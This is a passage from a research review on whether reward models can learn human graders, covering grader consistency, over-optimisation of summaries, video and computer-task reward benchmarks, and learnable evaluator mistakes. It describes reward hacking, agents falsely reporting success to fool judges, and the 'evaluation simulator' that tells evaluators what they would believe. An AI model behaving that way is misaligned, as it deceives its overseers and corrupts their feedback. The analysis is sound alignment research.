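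Model graders aren't fully consistent either. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports that when the order of presentation of research ideas was reversed, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdicts on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness at least 89.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 kept its verdicts on these criteria at least 80.3% of the time, but only 72% to 76% of the time on significance and clarity. Some of these changes in verdict may reflect a stable preference for whichever idea comes first, which a reward model could learn if it knew the order.

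Only *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives both repeat consistency and model accuracy for the same kind of comparison. Participants chose between two answers to their own past queries, one of which drew on stored memories about them. When they had strongly preferred one answer, they chose it again three days later in 34 of 46 cases, or 74%. Existing reward models, given the query and the memories, predicted 58.8% of strong preferences on average. By itself, this 15-point gap could look like an early sign that the graders are hard to learn.

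The gap closed almost completely with very little training. The researchers had a language model propose about a dozen features, such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user, and fitted a weight to each. With fewer than 300 comparisons in total, this simple model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of people not in its training data. Most of the gap had come from using reward models trained on other graders and other tasks. It is unclear whether anything harder to learn remains. The 74% repeat consistency is based on only 46 repeats, so its standard error is about 6.5 points, and even a true consistency of 74% allows an accuracy ceiling as high as 85%.

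None of these studies plots learning curves for several model sizes and families on comparisons that its graders judged twice, so the signature of a hard grader is largely untested. In most of the human studies, people repeated between two thirds and four fifths of their verdicts, and good reward models often reach a held-out accuracy in or near that range. This gives no sign of a large hard component, but the figures come from different people and tasks, and a small hard component could easily go unnoticed. A direct test would be affordable, since asking graders to repeat 500 verdicts would cost $150 at the 30 cents per comparison that the *AlpacaFarm* team paid, and would measure their consistency with a standard error of about two percentage points.

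### Learning from the grader's reasons

A rule that is hard to learn from verdicts alone can become easy if the learner also sees the steps that led to them. In the parity example, suppose the grader writes down a running result after checking each of the ten properties. The first result depends on a single bit, which the learner can find by testing 1,000 candidates. Each later result depends on the previous one and one new bit, so finding that bit takes another 1,000 tests. Learning the whole rule takes about 10,000 tests instead of roughly 10^23, and occasional slips no longer make the problem intractable.

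Joshi and colleagues study this effect for rules that a machine applies one step at a time. At each step, the machine computes a weighted sum of the preceding bits and adds a 1 to the end of the string if the sum reaches a threshold, or a 0 if it doesn't. The last bit added is the answer. Earlier work had shown that an efficient learner can learn all such rules if it sees every step, but that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can do so from the answers alone. By analogy, a grader might write that response A cites a study, that the study doesn't exist, and that B is therefore better. A model trained on these notes has to learn three fairly easy steps instead of one hard judgment.

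The new result, from Joshi and colleagues, is that the steps may stop helping when they come from several sources that always reach the same answer in different ways. Learning can remain cryptographically hard if two sources each handle a different part of the inputs, even when the learner knows which source produced each example. It can also remain hard if every source covers all kinds of input but the examples are mixed together without source labels. Sorting such a mixture by source makes learning easy again.

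For reward modelling, this suggests recording who wrote each explanation and giving each grader a broad range of comparisons, instead of sending all the code to one person and all the essays to another. The suggestion is tentative because the theorems concern the worst case, and real graders differ in their verdicts as well as their reasons. Joshi and colleagues also give an efficient method for a learner that can choose which examples to have explained. The learner requests small batches of explanations, each batch from a single source, and the number it needs from any one source doesn't grow as the target accuracy rises.

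All this assumes that the written steps are the ones that produced the verdict, but people's explanations often don't describe how they actually decided. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page asking for an explanation showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. One person, who had picked a response linking the name "morning star" to Venus, praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

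A reward model trained on such explanations could learn to produce convincing reasons without getting better at predicting verdicts. Researchers could test this by training one model with the explanations and another without them, then comparing their accuracy on verdicts the grader has repeated. Those repeats should come from comparisons the grader never had to explain, because explaining a verdict may make a grader more likely to repeat it. In earlier experiments cited in the same study, people who had been misled about their choices tended to stick to the false version later.

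## What accuracy on held-out comparisons does not test

According to premise 3, average accuracy on unseen comparisons is the right measure of whether a reward model has learned a grader. That average gives every comparison in the test set the same weight, but training an assistant against the reward model pushes the assistant towards whatever the reward model overrates, even if it was rare in the test set.

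### How little a rare failure costs

Suppose 0.5% of comparisons depend on a rule that a reward model can't learn. The model guesses on these and gets half right, so its accuracy falls by a quarter of a point. In a test set of 5,000 comparisons, that is 12 or 13 extra errors, but the standard error of the error count is about 32 at 72% accuracy. Even if researchers knew exactly what accuracy to expect without these comparisons, they would need a test set of about 130,000 for a quarter of a point to equal two standard errors. In practice, their estimates of the accuracy ceiling are uncertain by several points.

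Whether a small loss of accuracy matters depends on how the errors relate to the reward model's scores. For example, graders might always reject code with a certain security hole that the reward model can't detect. If the hole is unrelated to the score, choosing high-scoring code leaves the hole as rare as before. But if code with the hole tends to be shorter and simpler, and the reward model scores such code higher, choosing high-scoring code makes the hole more common.

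In the worst case, the reward model scores such code above everything else. If one response in 400 has the hole, then about 0.5% of comparisons pair a response that has it with one that doesn't. The model gets all of these wrong, which still costs only half a point of accuracy. Now a developer generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. That response has the hole whenever any of the n does, so the probability is

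1 − (1 − 1/400)^n.

This is 4% for n = 16, 22% for n = 100 and 92% for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning can go further, because each high score makes the assistant more likely to write such code again.

Judging the responses that a reward model selects, as in the gold-model experiments that found growth with √(log M), would expose the problem.

### Summaries that got worse as their scores rose

Stiennon and colleagues saw over-optimisation with human graders in 2020. They trained their summarisers to maximise

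R = r − β log(π/π₀),

where r is the reward model's score, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained summariser and the original one give to the summary. The larger β is, the closer the summariser stays to its starting point. The team trained a range of summarisers against an early reward model, varying β, and asked the contractors to compare the results with the summaries that the Reddit posters had written.

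Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the contractors' approval fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, until its scores were anti-correlated with human preference. The reward model did not change, so its held-out accuracy was the same whether optimising against it made the summaries better or worse.

Stiennon and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's limited capacity and to a small amount of data from a narrow range of summaries. The experiment doesn't test these explanations separately, but it gives no reason to think that the contractors were hard to learn. The same thing happened when the team optimised ROUGE, a formula that measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE matched the contractors' choices in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from ordinary models, but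 only about 50% when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback. The reward models matched 62% of the choices in such comparisons. These comparisons may be harder partly because of noise, since people probably disagree more when both summaries are good.

The reward model's bias towards length is easier to diagnose. The 6.7-billion-parameter model was only 1.3 points behind people across all edits, but nearly 14 points behind on edits that improved a summary by shortening it. If more than about a tenth of the edits shortened the summary, the model must have done better than people on the rest. The bias may have helped it there when the longer version was better.

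Noise can't explain the larger gap, because the people were judging the same edits. Difficulty is also an unlikely explanation, since length is easy to compute and the model only has to give it less weight. The models trained on forum votes in *WorldPM* relied less on length as their data grew, which suggests that the summarisation model had too little training on such cases. The bias also affected the trained summarisers, which wrote longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser's advantage over one trained only on human-written examples.

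### Videos with one property changed

Edits make good tests because they change one thing at a time. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used them to test reward models that score AI-generated videos. Each pair contains a video from a strong generator and a second version made worse in a known way, with 1,000 pairs for each of eight changes. Because the second version is worse by design, the pairs need no human labels. The researchers also had raters judge 45 pairs of each kind to check that people notice the changes.

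| Change | Best of nine reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Segments put in a different order | 60.8% | 100% |
| Frames held so that motion stutters | 71.6% | 93% |
| Motion regenerated between original frames | 84.7% | 100% |
| One detail of the prompt changed | 78.9% | 98% |
| Fewer processing steps | 80.5% | 84% |
| Weaker generator, same first frame | 76.3% | 98% |
| Weaker generator | 89.6% | 98% |
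| Weakest generator | 81.6% | 100% |

People did better than every reward model on every change, though with 45 pairs the lead on processing steps could be due to chance. The best reward model overall, VideoReward, averaged 73.3%, compared with 96.4% for people.

Across the nine models, scores on five published benchmarks correlated weakly at best with accuracy on the reordered videos (rank correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.37). With only nine models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so these results cannot rule out a moderate relationship. But there is good reason to expect a weak one, because the names of the two generators are enough to predict 74% to 78% of the labels on existing preference benchmarks. A reward model could therefore reach a respectable held-out accuracy by recognising each generator's style, without learning anything about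 the order of events.

The raters chose the original over the reordered video in all 45 pairs, so noise doesn't explain the models' failure on these videos. Showing the models more frames raised accuracy by only 1.5 points on average, so a lack of frames wasn't the main problem either. Training made a much larger difference. Li and colleagues trained two reward models with 2 billion parameters on 160,000 constructed pairs, 20,000 for each change, and the models scored 84.9% and 89.5% on reordered videos from new prompts. Most of the gap therefore came from too little training on such cases. The remaining 10 to 15 points may come from the models' small size or from something harder to learn.

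A new reward model that had never trained on human preferences was less accurate than VideoReward, which has the same architecture and size, on three of four benchmarks with human labels, by 1.7 to 5.2 points. It was 3.8 points more accurate on the fourth. Researchers then used each reward model to train a video generator and asked people to compare the results. The generator trained with the new model won 266 of its 480 comparisons, while the one trained with VideoReward won 208 of 480. A developer who chose the reward model that was more accurate on most of these benchmarks would have picked the one that produced the less popular generator.

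### Computer tasks that only look finished

Constructed flaws may differ from those that arise in use. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected real attempts by AI agents to carry out tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. They prompted 27 models to judge whether each attempt had succeeded, using the agent's written record of its thoughts and actions and the last five screenshots. Three people also labelled each attempt independently, and when they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined it together and decided. The labels concern single attempts, not comparisons, and most of the models had no training on these graders' verdicts.

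The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of the 1,019 attempts. On 284 that the team had singled out as hard, it was right 69.7% of the time, no better than a judge that always answered "fail". These figures imply that the hard attempts, just over a quarter of the data, accounted for more than four fifths of its errors. Some drop was inevitable on attempts chosen for their difficulty, but many of them were of one kind, in which the agent's final message claimed a success that the agent hadn't achieved.

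People found these attempts difficult too. All three graders agreed on 75% of the attempts they labelled, and the hard subset comes mostly from the rest. When graders split two to one, two of them match the final verdict if the reviewers side with the majority, and only one does if the reviewers overrule it. Individual graders were therefore right at most 67% of the time on average on those attempts, which is slightly below the best judge's score on the hard subset. The judge falls short mainly when compared with people who had time to discuss the case.

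Across all the judges, wrongly accepting a failed attempt was about three times as common as wrongly rejecting a successful one, so random slips don't explain the judges' errors. They also relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the written record changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges saw affected only 5% to 7%.

Training reduced this leniency, but by less than the rise in accuracy suggests. Sun and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on about 97,000 examples, which raised its accuracy on the hard subset from 39.4% to 60.2%. Since 70% of the attempts in that subset were failures, a model can gain accuracy there just by answering "fail" more often. The trained model correctly identified 57.6% of the hard failures, up from 14.1%, but 66.3% of the hard successes, down from 97.7%. The average of the two rates rose by six points, from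 55.9% to 61.9%.

That doesn't show that existing learners can't learn the hard cases. The training labels came from strong AI judges, and the team kept only attempts on which nearly all the judges agreed, which probably removed most of the hard ones. A fair test would train a model on many careful human verdicts about hard attempts.

The errors would matter most in reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues calculate that even a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts. If 57% of the attempts were failures, as in their data, the best judge would miss 11% of those failures and reward about 3,200 of them. These would tend to be the failures reported most convincingly as successes, so the agent would learn to write such reports.

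### Different accuracy in different subjects

An average can also hide differences between subjects. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models on the same human preferences, using only pairs with a clear winner. One is a private 32-billion-parameter model, developed at the company behind Chatbot Arena and trained on more than five million human comparisons. The other is the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which had scored 70.6% on an earlier set of Arena votes.

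| Subject | Pairs | Private model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The private model is about 13 points ahead over all 891 pairs, but its lead ranges from 6 points on specialist knowledge to nearly 17 on coding and mathematics. The public model's errors can't all be noise, since the private model predicted many more of the same verdicts. The public model's smaller size, different training data or both could explain the gap.

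There is no similar check on the private model. It may do better on mathematics than on coding because people agree more about mathematics, because code is harder to judge, or because its training data covers mathematics better. Without a measure of how often people agree in each subject, we can't tell these explanations apart. The samples are also small, with standard errors of about three points for the private model in coding and mathematics.

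Another result shows that many of the errors are systematic. The team used each reward model to score answers from 18 AI assistants to 500 everyday prompts, then ranked the assistants by score. Random errors would mostly cancel out over 500 prompts, so the two rankings would be similar, but their correlation was only 0.25. At least one reward model must consistently give some assistants higher scores because of something that doesn't affect the other model's scores. In the other three subjects, rankings based on the private model's scores had correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 with Arena's public leaderboards, compared with 0.25 to 0.54 for the public model. Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because an assistant can learn to exploit them.

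### Learning a grader's mistakes

Graders make mistakes too, and a reward model that has learned a grader well will reproduce many of them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define which mistakes a learner will pick up. Their subject is how to train an AI to report what it believes, even about facts that its developers can't check. Let x be what the AI observes, Y the true answer to a question, and E the answer that the evaluator believes. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for some question in training,

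the most probable value of E given x ≠ the most probable value of Y given x.

For a reward model, E is the response the grader picks and Y is the one that is really better. Suppose that in some comparisons one response is true but cautious, and the other is false but confident. If a grader picks the true response 70% of the time and otherwise slips at random, the mistakes aren't learnable in this sense, because the most probable verdict is still the right one. If a grader is impressed by confidence and picks the false response 70% of the time, the mistakes are learnable. The best possible reward model predicts either grader's picks with 70% accuracy, but it scores the true response higher when trained on the first grader and the false response higher when trained on the second.

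Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, any AI that performs optimally in it will be dishonest. It will give the answers the evaluator would believe rather than the ones it considers most likely to be true. They call such an AI an evaluation simulator.

Imitating the grader's mistakes is a failure in an assistant, but it is part of what a reward model is meant to do. Learnable mistakes therefore don't refute premise 3, but they do allow a reward model to satisfy it perfectly and still be a bad guide to which response is better.

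This definition counts a grader's mistakes as "learnable" however hard they are to learn. Mistakes that followed a pseudorandom function would qualify, although no efficient learner could predict them. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the AI uses its information optimally. A real reward model will learn simpler mistakes, such as favoring confident answers, but may miss more intricate ones.

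Another of their theorems covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. In their example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label in the training data is right. A model could learn to predict whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. Both rules have a held-out accuracy of 100% on code the engineer can judge, and they differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Testing on more code of the same kind as the training data therefore can't reveal which rule the model has learned. Under the theorem, a training method that doesn't favour any of several equally capable AIs may produce the one that predicts the engineer's labels, called the evaluation simulator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and real training methods usually favour some rules over others.

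### Learnability is always relative to a distribution

A defender of premise 3 can reply that every ordinary claim of learnability is about a particular distribution. PAC learning, for example, tests a predictor on the distribution that supplied its training examples. A speech recogniser can learn English without being able to transcribe Finnish. On this view, over-optimised summaries and reordered videos show only that the reward models were used outside the range in which they had been tested.

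High average accuracy does give some protection close to that range. Keeping the best of n responses can make any type of response at most n times as common. If one response in 400 has a flaw, at most 4% of the responses chosen from sets of 16 will have it, even if the reward model gives flawed responses the highest scores. The β term in the summarisation project was similarly meant to keep the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on.

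Developers who want to optimise harder can collect fresh labels. Stiennon and colleagues describe a cycle in which people compare outputs from the newly trained summariser, the reward model trains on the enlarged dataset, and the summariser trains again. This can make rare cases common enough to learn from, because once an assistant has learned to exploit a flaw, its new outputs will contain plenty of examples. If a case accounts for 0.5% of comparisons, finding 20,000 examples by random sampling takes 4 million comparisons. *IsoVRBench* constructed 20,000 examples for each change, but this was possible only because the researchers knew which flaws to create.

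Fresh labels also help to show whether a reward model performs poorly because the graders' rule is hard to learn or because it had too little training. If accuracy on the new comparisons starts low and recovers after retraining, the model had been trained on too few cases. If accuracy stays near 50% after retraining, even though graders reliably repeat their verdicts, existing methods may be unable to learn the rule, and further optimisation is likely to lead back to the same flaw.

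But the reply implies that a learning curve cannot establish once and for all that human graders are learnable. Training an assistant changes the distribution of comparisons, so accuracy measured before training is weak evidence of accuracy on the responses the assistant gives afterwards. Developers have to measure accuracy again on the new responses, and the work this takes affects whether the grader is learnable in practice. For *OSReward*, labelling and checking took about 800 hours of human work, or 47 minutes for each attempt in the final collection. The labels also arrive after the agent has acted, which is acceptable if it wrote a bad summary but not if it deleted someone's files.

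Retraining the reward model on fresh labels corrects only the flaws that graders notice. If optimisation leads to responses that fool the graders, the graders will favour those responses in the new labels, and the reward model's held-out accuracy may rise as it learns to predict their preferences.
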